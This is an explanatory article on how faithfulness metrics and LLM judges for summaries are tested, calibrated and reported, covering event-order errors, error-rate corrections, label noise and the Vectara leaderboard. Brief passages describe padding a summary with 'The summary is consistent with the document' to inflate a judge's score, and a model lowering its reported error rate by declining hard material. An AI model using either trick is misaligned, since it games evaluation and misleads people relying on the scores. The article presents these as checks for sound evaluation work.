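These averages hide some instability because increases and decreases cancel out. The fixed-rule version of SummaC changed by only 0.01 on average when GPT-4o paraphrased the legal summaries or replaced words with synonyms. But when Mujahid and colleagues averaged the size of the changes over all the edits, regardless of direction, the fixed-rule version was the second least stable metric on legal text, after AlignScore.

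Stable scores alone do not make a metric good. BARTScore gave the original summaries of stories and papers an average of 0.03, so its scores could hardly fall. The trained SummaC gave between 0.22 and 0.24 to nearly every version of the story and paper summaries. The study included no corrected or deliberately damaged summaries, so it cannot show whether a metric with stable scores would detect an error.

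### When the edit changes the meaning

The negation results depend on whether GPT-4o followed its instructions to preserve meaning, for example by changing "The bridge is closed" to "The bridge is not open". The entailment model classified 54% to 68% of the negated sentences as contradictions, depending on the collection, compared with at most 5.2% for any other edit.

Mujahid and colleagues reply that a sentence can look contradictory on its own even if the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. That may be true of some sentences, but their published example contains plain reversals. The original says certain neural networks learn from observations of fluids, and the rewritten version says they do not. An open problem that "remains unsolved" becomes one that "remains solved".

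If many of the negated summaries are like this one, the steep drops in MiniCheck and UniEval scores are at least partly correct, and the metrics whose scores barely changed would be the ones that failed. AlignScore fell only from 0.21 to 0.20 on the scientific papers, although more than half the negated sentences appeared to contradict the original. The evidence that MiniCheck and UniEval fail on harmless negation therefore comes mainly from Ramprasad and Wallace's shorter texts. A model also wrote the edits to those texts, and the researchers checked only some of them.

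Shortening raises a milder form of the same problem. In a published example, the shorter version of a story summary leaves out several details without adding any errors. Because it makes fewer claims, its average score across those claims can legitimately change.

### The effect of the retrieved passages

Every metric except MiniCheck scores each summary sentence against only the passages retrieved for it. Rewording a sentence changes its embedding, so the system may retrieve different passages. A lower score could then come from the retrieval rather than the metric. Scoring both versions against the same passages would separate the two causes, but the study did not do this.

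The size of the passages can affect a metric's score more than the wording does. Wider passages raised AlignScore's average by 0.28 for court judgments, twice as much as paraphrasing lowered it. They also raised it from 0.10 to 0.24 for stories and from 0.15 to 0.27 for papers. UniEval's score changed by no more than 0.03 in any collection. MiniCheck scored 0.60 on court judgments with the widest passages and 0.84 in the rewording test, probably because it read the whole document in that test.

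AlignScore and BARTScore also fell most steeply for broad claims that resembled many parts of a judgment or story, while UniEval and MiniCheck changed less. Mujahid and colleagues interpret the fall as a loss of reliability, but the claims had no human labels, so scores may have fallen because broad claims were more often unsupported.

### True statements in a false order

All these tests change individual sentences. A text can also mislead through the order of its sentences, even if each one is true. Suppose a council report says that engineers found cracks in a bridge, the council then closed it, and shopkeepers then complained. A summary reads, "Shopkeepers complained about the Harrow Street bridge. The council closed it. Engineers found cracks." A reader would probably conclude that the council closed the bridge because of the complaints.

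A metric that splits this summary into claims produces "Shopkeepers complained", "The council closed the bridge" and "Engineers found cracks". The report supports all three, so the summary scores 1. The split removes the words "then" and "later", which contain the false content. A better verifier would not catch the error, because no claim it receives is wrong.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built MontageLie, a benchmark of texts that keep a source's events but change their order. They started with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, and a program shuffled them. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new account one event at a time, having been told that each event happened after the previous ones. Human reviewers of 200 accounts found that at least 96% at every difficulty level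 differed in meaning from the original, and at least 98% kept the events unchanged.

The difficulty depends on the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Five events form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events reverses 10% of the pairs, which falls in the hardest level (5% to 15%). At the easiest level, 80% to 90% of the pairs are reversed.

The table shows how often each metric ranks a correct account above a false one, in percent, where chance is 50.

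| Metric | Easiest level | Hardest level | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| SummaC, trained | 56.5 | 55.7 | 55.9 |
| AlignScore | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, whole text | 65.8 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FActScore, which checks atomic claims, performed at chance. Its verifier, GPT-4o-mini, did 14 points better when it read the whole account. The metrics that check sentences did slightly better than FActScore, perhaps because a sentence can contain two events and the link between them.

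DoveScore is the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose. It separates claims about events from descriptive claims, such as "The bridge has steel beams", and checks each against the source. It then takes the supported events and lists them twice, in the order they happened according to the source and according to the summary. The score is

α · S_E · S_O + (1 − α) · S_D,

where S_E and S_D are the shares of event claims and descriptive claims that the source supports, α is the share of all claims that concern events, and S_O is one minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order.

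Suppose the misleading bridge summary also contains one descriptive claim. Three of its four claims are events, so α is 0.75. All the claims are supported, so S_E and S_D are both 1. All three pairs of events are reversed, so S_O is 0 and the DoveScore is 0.25. A faithful summary that started with the complaints and then explained the earlier closure would still score 1, provided the model identified the order of events correctly.

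DoveScore's average is nearly 15 points higher than FActScore's with the same underlying model, but only one point higher than the plain GPT-4o-mini judge's. At the hardest level, it does slightly worse than the judge. Most of the improvement over FActScore therefore comes from considering order at all, which the judge already does because it reads the whole text. With DoveScore, a user can also see whether a low score comes from a false claim or a false order.

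One misplaced event in a long text barely affects the score. Twenty events form 190 pairs, so swapping two neighbours lowers S_O by about 0.005, even if the swap reverses cause and effect. DoveScore also covers only order, so it would miss a false causal link in a summary that kept the events in sequence, unless the splitter extracted that link as a separate claim. The experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and current judges may detect these false accounts more often.

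### Generating tests for a particular metric

The edits in these studies came from fixed lists, which suit some metrics better than others because the correct change in score can depend on the metric. Adding a relevant detail, for example, should lower a concision score but may raise a coverage score. The test library by Dev and colleagues uses a fixed list that includes layout changes, paraphrases, longer and shorter versions, and rewrites that should reverse the judge's decision.

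*SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) automates the choice of edits by giving an AI agent a scorer's description, its code and some sample texts. The agent works out what the scorer must be able to do, then writes "recipes" that each pair an edit with its expected effect on the score. One recipe for toxicity adds insults without swear words, and the score should not fall by more than a small allowance for noise. A comparable recipe for faithfulness might add an unsupported year to a summary and require that the score not rise.

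The agent then applies each recipe to real texts. A panel of three runs of GPT-5.2 votes on three questions about the result:

1. Does the recipe fit what the scorer is supposed to measure?
2. Does the new text contain the edit that the recipe describes?
3. Does the expected effect apply to this particular text?

Only about 57% of the generated cases passed all three checks, even though Claude Opus 5 wrote them. Some cases failed because the recipe was unsuitable, which was true of 19% of recipes. More often, the recipe was suitable but the text didn't contain the edit it described. Only 71% of the texts with suitable recipes did. Without these checks, many apparent faults in a scorer could have been faults in the test, as may have happened with the negated summaries.

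Across five scorers, 77 of 133 recipes produced a valid set of tests, and 31 of these exposed at least one fault. The fixed library produced 21 valid sets, and ten of them exposed a fault. None of its sets exposed a fault in the scorers for professionalism or toxicity.

Ludwick and Hsiao also ranked 11 faithfulness judges by how many tests each passed, and compared this with a ranking by how well each separated faithful from unfaithful summaries in FaithBench, a human-labelled dataset. The correlation with the FaithBench ranking was 0.85 for the generated tests and 0.10 for the fixed library. This is encouraging evidence that such tests measure something useful, but the comparison covers only 11 judges. The fixed library also had only 55 tests against 165 generated ones, so chance affects its ranking more, and no person checked the panel's decisions.

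### A protocol for testing a metric

A team can test its own metric in a few days with its own documents:

1. Collect 40 summaries that contain a known error, preferably errors that the team's model really made. Include several types, such as wrong names, wrong numbers and wrong relations between events.
2. Correct each summary by changing as few words as possible.
3. Make three harmless edits to each faulty summary, such as a paraphrase, a version with synonyms and a version with a negation. A model can write them, but a person who has not seen the scores should read every one and discard any that changes a claim.
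4. Score all the versions with the same settings and, where possible, the same source passages. If the metric gives different scores on repeated runs, average several runs.
5. Find the size of change that 95% of the harmless edits stay within. Count the corrections that raise the score by more than this.

These are invented results for two metrics.

| | Metric E | Metric F |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise after a correction | 0.20 | 0.08 |
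| Change that 95% of harmless edits stay within | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Corrections that raise the score by more than that | 9 of 40 | 34 of 40 |

Metric E responds more strongly to corrections than Metric F does, but it responds even more strongly to wording, so most changes in its score can't be interpreted. Metric F is the better choice. Its rate of 85% over 40 pairs has a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 93%.

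Three further checks need only about ten summaries each. Appending "The summary is consistent with the document" to a summary should not raise its score. Rewriting a summary to put true events in the wrong order should lower the score. Finally, if the team changes a well-known fact in a source, a summary that follows the altered source should score higher than one that states the real fact.

Each failure needs a different repair. If empty sentences raise the score, the team can remove them before scoring and report the lowest claim score alongside the average. If the metric misses events in the wrong order, a judge that reads the whole text can check the order separately. A judge that scores claims against real-world facts instead of the altered source is a poor choice for fiction or breaking news. A trained verifier may suit those documents better if it passes the same check.

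## Estimating error rates and ranking systems with an imperfect metric

People use faithfulness metrics mainly to estimate how often a system makes unsupported claims and to rank systems by that rate. Both the estimate and the ranking can be wrong even if the metric judges most individual claims correctly. Suppose a summarizer makes 1,000 claims about a council's web pages, and 10% of them are unsupported. The metric flags 80% of the unsupported claims, but also 15% of the supported ones.

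| | Claims | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 100 | 80 |
| Supported | 900 | 135 |
| All | 1,000 | 215 |

The metric flags 21.5% of the claims as unsupported, more than twice the true rate, and only 80 of the 215 flags (37%) are correct. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are nine times as many supported claims as unsupported ones.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether a metric overestimates or underestimates the error rate depends on the true rate. The metric above overestimates it when fewer than 43% of the claims are unsupported and underestimates it when more are. For a more lenient metric, with a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 2%, the switch happens at about 5%, so it would underestimate the error rates of most systems.

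### Correcting the flagged share

Let e be the true share of unsupported claims, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate. The flagged share p is then

p = D · e + F · (1 − e), which gives e = (p − F) / (D − F).

In the example, the formula gives (21.5 − 15) / (80 − 15) = 6.5 / 65, or 10%, which is the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, in 1978 for medical screening tests. The estimator assumes that the metric is better than guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes, so D must be larger than F.

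The correction still works if the summarizer gets worse. If 30% of its claims were unsupported, the metric would flag 34.5%, and the formula would return 30%. The correction fails if the metric's error rates change. For example, if the council starts summarizing planning notices, their plainer wording might lower the false alarm rate to 10%. If the true error rate is still 10%, the metric now flags 17% of claims, and the old correction gives (17 − 15) / 65, or about 3%. The estimate is much worse even though the metric has improved, and the tester cannot tell from the flagged share alone whether the summarizer has really improved.

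It is easy to assume that error rates are constant without checking. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model recognized 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then applied the correction to results from a set of 65,704 pairs, and they list the assumption of constant error rates across that set as a limitation.

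D, F and p must also count the same thing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor automated transaction agents, the detection rate of about 20% counts types of error, but the flagged share counts individual turns of conversation. The paper therefore treats its corrected rates only as rough illustrations. The judge flagged nothing in the study's main batch, and the paper concludes that without human labels, a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate. If the judge were known to detect 20% of faulty turns, finding no flags in 1,000 turns would limit the true rate to about 1.5%. If its detection rate is unknown, the same result could come from a judge that detects nothing.

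### How precise the corrected rate is

To estimate D and F, people have to label a sample of claims, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues account for it with a variance formula. In the notation used here, it is

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + e² · D(1 − D)/u + (1 − e)² · F(1 − F)/s] / (D − F)²,

where n is the number of claims the metric scored, and u and s are the numbers of unsupported and supported claims that people labelled. The division by (D − F)² makes a weak metric very imprecise.

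Suppose people label 200 random claims from the summarizer and find 20 unsupported. The table shows the approximate 95% margin of error around an estimate of 10%.

| Method | Margin, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correction, with 1,000 claims scored by the metric | ±8.6 |
| Correction, with unlimited claims scored | ±7.7 |
| The 200 human labels alone | ±4.2 |
| Human labels adjusted by the metric, with unlimited claims scored | ±3.7 |

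The corrected estimate is less precise than the human labels used to calibrate it. Scoring more claims barely helps, since most of the uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate. With a much better metric (95% detection rate, 2% false alarm rate), the margin for unlimited claims would be ±2.2 points, and the correction would be worth using.

The last row uses a method called PPI++, which starts from the human labels instead of the metric:

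estimate = human rate in the sample + λ · (flagged share of all claims − flagged share of the sample).

The best weight λ in this example is about 0.35. If people found 11% of the sample unsupported, and the metric flagged 24% of the sample but 21.5% of all claims, the estimate would be 11 − 0.35 × 2.5, or 10.1%. The formula lowers the estimate because, judging by the metric, the sample was slightly worse than the full set of claims. If the metric is useless, λ falls to zero and the estimate depends only on the human labels.

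These margins assume that claims are independent, but one misreading can produce several false claims in the same summary. The study of AI reviewers handled a similar problem by calculating its intervals from resamples of whole papers instead of single pairs. A tester can likewise resample whole summaries.

### Equal accuracy with different errors

Picking the metric with the best benchmark score does not remove the need for calibration, because metrics with similar scores can flag different claims. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five verifiers on the human-labelled datasets of LLM-AggreFact, which they divided into 14. The two best verifiers, GPT-4-turbo and MiniCheck-7B, had average balanced accuracies of 76.2% and 77.4%. Yet on five of the 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one of them were flagged by both. A developer who read the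 flagged claims to diagnose errors could reach different conclusions depending on the metric.

Two metrics can have similar balanced accuracy but different detection and false alarm rates. On questions written by experts, GPT-4-turbo and MiniCheck-7B both had a balanced accuracy of about 60%, but GPT-4-turbo detected 53% of unsupported claims with a false alarm rate of 32%, while MiniCheck-7B detected 67% with a false alarm rate of 47%.

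The next table shows the effect on estimated error rates for six systems that summarized dialogues from the MediaSum collection. Each range runs from the lowest system's rate to the highest. MiniCheck-RoBERTa is a smaller relative of MiniCheck-7B. All numbers are percentages.

| | Balanced accuracy | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Unsupported claims | Summaries with an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
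| GPT-4-turbo | 68.5 | 40.7 | 3.7 | 6.3–12.7 | 19.2–26.9 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 72.1 | 52.5 | 8.4 | 15.2–18.7 | 29.8–40.4 |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 68.8 | 62.7 | 25.1 | 29.7–35.6 | 58.7–78.8 |
| Human labels | – | – | – | 18.6–20.4 | 37.5–49.0 |

GPT-4-turbo and MiniCheck-RoBERTa have almost the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4-turbo flags far too few errors and MiniCheck-RoBERTa far too many. These miscounts grow when whole summaries are scored, because one wrong verdict can change the result for a summary. For one system, people found an unsupported claim in 49% of summaries, while GPT-4-turbo flagged 19% and MiniCheck-RoBERTa 79%.

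A metric that does well on one kind of text can fail on another. MiniCheck-7B came closest to the human labels on the dialogues, but on answers to web questions it flagged 26.2% of Llama 2 70B's claims as unsupported, while people found 3.6% unsupported.

### Wrong rankings

Godbole and Jia also checked whether the metrics could be used to identify which systems differed. They took eight datasets with at least six systems each and tested every pair of systems for a statistically significant difference, first with the human labels and then with each metric's labels. On average, GPT-4-turbo's labels gave the wrong result for about 26% of pairs and MiniCheck-7B's for about 20%. These errors were either significant differences that the human labels didn't show or failures to detect ones that they did. When the human labels showed a significant difference, neither metric scored the worse system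 significantly higher.

A false difference between systems can still lead to a bad decision. The human labels show no significant difference between any two of the six dialogue summarizers. GPT-4-turbo gave one summarizer an error rate of 6.3% and the others 11.2% to 12.7%, so a buyer would have thought the first was about twice as reliable. Its true error rate was 19.2%, in the middle of the group.

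The metrics and systems in this study date from 2024 or earlier. But verifiers have improved only slightly since then, so testers shouldn't assume the problem has gone away.

### When one system is harder to check than another

A metric's error rates depend on how a system writes. Godbole and Jia grouped claims by the share of their word pairs that also appeared in the source. The metrics they tested often missed unsupported claims that copied the source's wording, catching only about half of them in summaries and long answers. The metrics also raised more false alarms on supported claims that used new wording.

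Evidence spread across a document caused false alarms too. When Godbole and Jia ran MiniCheck-7B on long documents in 500-token chunks instead of all at once, its false alarm rate on claims from Wikipedia rose from 16% to 37%, while its detection rate rose only from 87% to 91%.

A metric can therefore penalize a system for paraphrasing or for combining distant facts. Here is an invented comparison of two summarizers.

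| | System G, copies closely | System H, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| True share of unsupported claims | 10% | 8% |
| Detection rate | 70% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 20% |
| Flagged share | 11.5% | 24.8% |
| Corrected with system G's rates | 10% | 30% |
| Corrected with each system's own rates | 10% | 8% |

System H is slightly better than system G, but the metric flags more than twice as many of H's claims as G's. Correcting both results with the metric's error rates on system G widens this false gap.

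Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this pattern in real data. Two judges graded answers to exam questions by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did better on Qwen's. When Fiedler corrected each model with its own error rates, the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

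In mathematics, the two models were nearly equal, and the judge's error rates did not differ significantly between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. When two systems are close, a shared correction can therefore mislead even if a test finds no significant difference in error rates.

Godbole and Jia tried two remedies on MiniCheck-7B: the correction formula and a new threshold for flagging claims. They calibrated each with human labels for one system, then estimated the error rates of five other systems. They set the threshold so that the share of claims flagged for the first system matched the rate from the human labels. The table shows the average error of the estimates in percentage points.

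| Type of text | No adjustment | Correction formula | Adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Answers to web questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Descriptions of businesses | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The formula made the estimates worse on three of the four types, mainly because it was calibrated on systems that made very few errors. If a sample contains only four unsupported claims and the metric happens to catch one, the estimated detection rate is 25%. With the numbers from the first example, the formula would give (21.5 − 15) / (25 − 15), or 65%. Godbole and Jia advise against calibrating on the system with the lowest error rate. When they calibrated on any of the four weaker systems for the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, the formula improved the estimates.

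Adjusting the threshold worked better because it makes missed errors and false alarms cancel out. It requires a metric that returns a score, not just a verdict, and the two cancel less exactly as the new system's error rate gets further from the first system's. Choosing the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy, a common practice, made the estimates worse on all four types of text.

### Errors and ambiguity in the human labels

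All these corrections treat human labels as the truth. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) checked 1,749 labelled examples from 14 fact-checking datasets, 11 of them from LLM-AggreFact. Four language models first gave their own verdicts. Two of the researchers then inspected the 344 examples where a model disagreed with the original label and three LLM judges approved its reasoning.

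| Result of the inspection | Examples |
|---|---|
| Original label wrong | 117 |
| Ambiguous | 159 |
| Original label right, model wrong | 68 |

Together, the wrong and ambiguous labels make up about 16% of the 1,749 examples. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers did not inspect examples on which all four models agreed with the label. Many of the wrong labels marked supported claims as unsupported. In one set of news summaries, the number of claims labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21 after cleaning, and the number labelled supported rose from 47 to 62. A test against the original labels would have counted some of a metric's correct verdicts as errors.

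Wrong labels also distort a local human check. Suppose 10% of claims are unsupported and people mislabel 6.7% of both the supported and the unsupported claims, the same share as in this audit. They would report that about 15% of claims are unsupported, because they would mislabel more supported claims than unsupported ones. Having two people label each claim and discuss their disagreements reduces this problem.

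Cleaning the data changed the ranking of verifiers. MiniCheck-7B fell from second to fifth of nine, behind three larger models that it had appeared to beat. OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. The selection method may have contributed to this change, because labels were corrected only where a large language model had disagreed with the original annotators. Seo and colleagues did not rank the four models that selected the examples, but other large models may reason similarly.

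More careful labelling wouldn't resolve the ambiguous examples, however. Seo and colleagues divided them into four main types. In 38%, the document was incomplete or only implied the answer. In 30%, the wording had more than one meaning. In 20%, the verdict depended on outside knowledge, such as knowing that "United" and the "Red Devils" are the same football club. In 10%, it depended on how much rounding to allow.

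Whether to remove ambiguous claims depends on the purpose of the test. Seo and colleagues removed them from their main benchmark and published them separately. This makes sense for comparing verifiers, since a verdict on an ambiguous claim mostly shows which convention the verifier follows. It works less well for estimating a system's error rate, because readers will still see the ambiguous claims. Suppose people label 200 claims about the bridge and find 168 supported, 14 unsupported and 18 ambiguous. Removing the ambiguous claims gives an error rate of 7.7%. Counting them as supported gives 7%, and counting them as errors gives 16%. If a report gives the range from 7% to 16%, a hospital can use the stricter number and a news site the more lenient one.

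### The Vectara leaderboard

Vectara's hallucination leaderboard, the best-known public ranking of faithfulness, shows how these choices affect published results. Vectara has each model summarize the same articles. A detector called HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Articles that a model declines to summarize are excluded from its hallucination rate, but Vectara reports how often the model answers as a separate "answer rate".

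Vectara sells the detector and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and its announcement of the current leaderboard ends by promoting both. The company has also ranked its own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, which appears fifth, at 0.9%, in Ecosyste.ms' *hallucination-leaderboard*, a copy of the leaderboard's project page from August 2025.

In late 2025, Vectara replaced the articles because the top models' rates had become too close to tell apart. The old set had 1,000 short documents, mainly news, and the August rates came from the 831 that every model had summarized. GPT-4o's rate on these was 1.5%, with a sampling margin of about ±0.8 points, and about 30 models had rates within that range. The new set has more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, covering subjects such as law, medicine and finance.

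| Model | Old articles, August 2025 | New articles, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high reasoning effort) | above 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | above 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 13.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rose from 44th place to first, while several reasoning models that had done well now had some of the higher rates.

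The higher rates do not show that models became less faithful, because the articles are harder and Vectara reports more hallucinations in long and complex ones. The rate also depends on summary length, because it is the percentage of summaries that contain any error. If 1% of a model's claims are unsupported and its errors are independent, about 5% of its summaries with five claims will contain an error, compared with about 22% of those with 25 claims. Longer articles usually lead to longer summaries, so the rate would rise even if each claim were as reliable as before. For the same reason, a model that writes more detailed summaries is at a disadvantage.

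The prompt changed too, and now forbids inference and limits summaries to 20% of the article's length. The detector has also gone through several versions. The August 2025 rates came from HHEM-2.1, and DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a third-party description of the project, lists HHEM-2.3 as of May 2026. A rate is therefore hard to interpret without its date, dataset and detector version.

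### Checking the leaderboard's detector

If a metric detects errors better than chance, the share of outputs it flags can't be lower than its false alarm rate. The leading model in August 2025 had a rate of 0.6%, so HHEM must have raised very few false alarms on that model's summaries. The low rates do not show how many hallucinations HHEM missed.

FaithBench is the human-labelled dataset that Ludwick and Hsiao used to rank judges. Its annotators, most of them experts in hallucination detection, labelled summaries by ten models from eight families. To save time, they concentrated on the summaries that automatic detectors disagreed about most. Each disagreement means that at least one detector was wrong, so the dataset is good for finding weaknesses. Detectors will be less accurate on it than on ordinary summaries.

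Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked at Vectara, developed an LLM judge called FaithJudge to address the limits of existing detectors. As *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes, the prompt for assessing a new summary includes hallucinations that people found in other models' summaries of the same article. These examples indicate which mistakes the article tends to cause. According to the paper, including them brings FaithJudge notably closer to human judgments than existing automatic methods. But the method needs human labels for every article, so it suits a fixed benchmark better than a stream of new documents.

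The table compares rates from the August 2025 leaderboard with those on the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025).

| Model | HHEM | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.0% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.3% | 20.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 7.7% | 9.8% |

FaithJudge gives every model a higher rate, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 moves from last of the six to first. The tasks differ as well as the detector, because the FaithJudge leaderboard also includes question answering and text written from structured data. The comparison shows that a model's rank can depend as much on the choice of test as on the model, but it doesn't show which ranking is right for a particular use.

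### What to report

A reader needs six pieces of information to interpret an error rate. The example below is an invented report on two systems that summarize council pages.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | Atomic claims, with the share of whole summaries that contain an error given separately |
| Denominator | 4,000 claims in 980 summaries by system J, which declined 20 of 1,000 pages |
| Metric | Name and version of the verifier, threshold of 0.5, full page as the source |
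| Local human check | Two people labelled 200 random claims from each system, with detection and false alarm rates for each |
| Uncertainty | 10% of system J's claims unsupported, 95% interval 6% to 14%, with ambiguous claims listed separately |
| Comparison | 8% for system K, a difference of 2 points with an interval of −4 to 8, so the systems are tied |

The description of the denominator should mention declined pages, because a model can lower its error rate by abstaining on hard material. The human check must cover both systems, since a metric may be harsher on one of them. Fiedler also recommends publishing the gap between D and F for each system, with an interval, and weakening the conclusion if the gap is small or differs between systems.

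Some benchmark papers also assess how reliable the benchmark is. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) compares 39 models for use in German public administration, and analyses the benchmark's statistical precision, the reliability of its LLM judges and the effect of rewording its prompts.

A ranking should show ties, for example by giving tied systems the same place. Separating tied systems can take many human labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between error rates of 10% and 8%, people would have to label about 3,200 independent claims from each system. If a team can label only 200, it can choose between the two systems on cost, speed or coverage instead.
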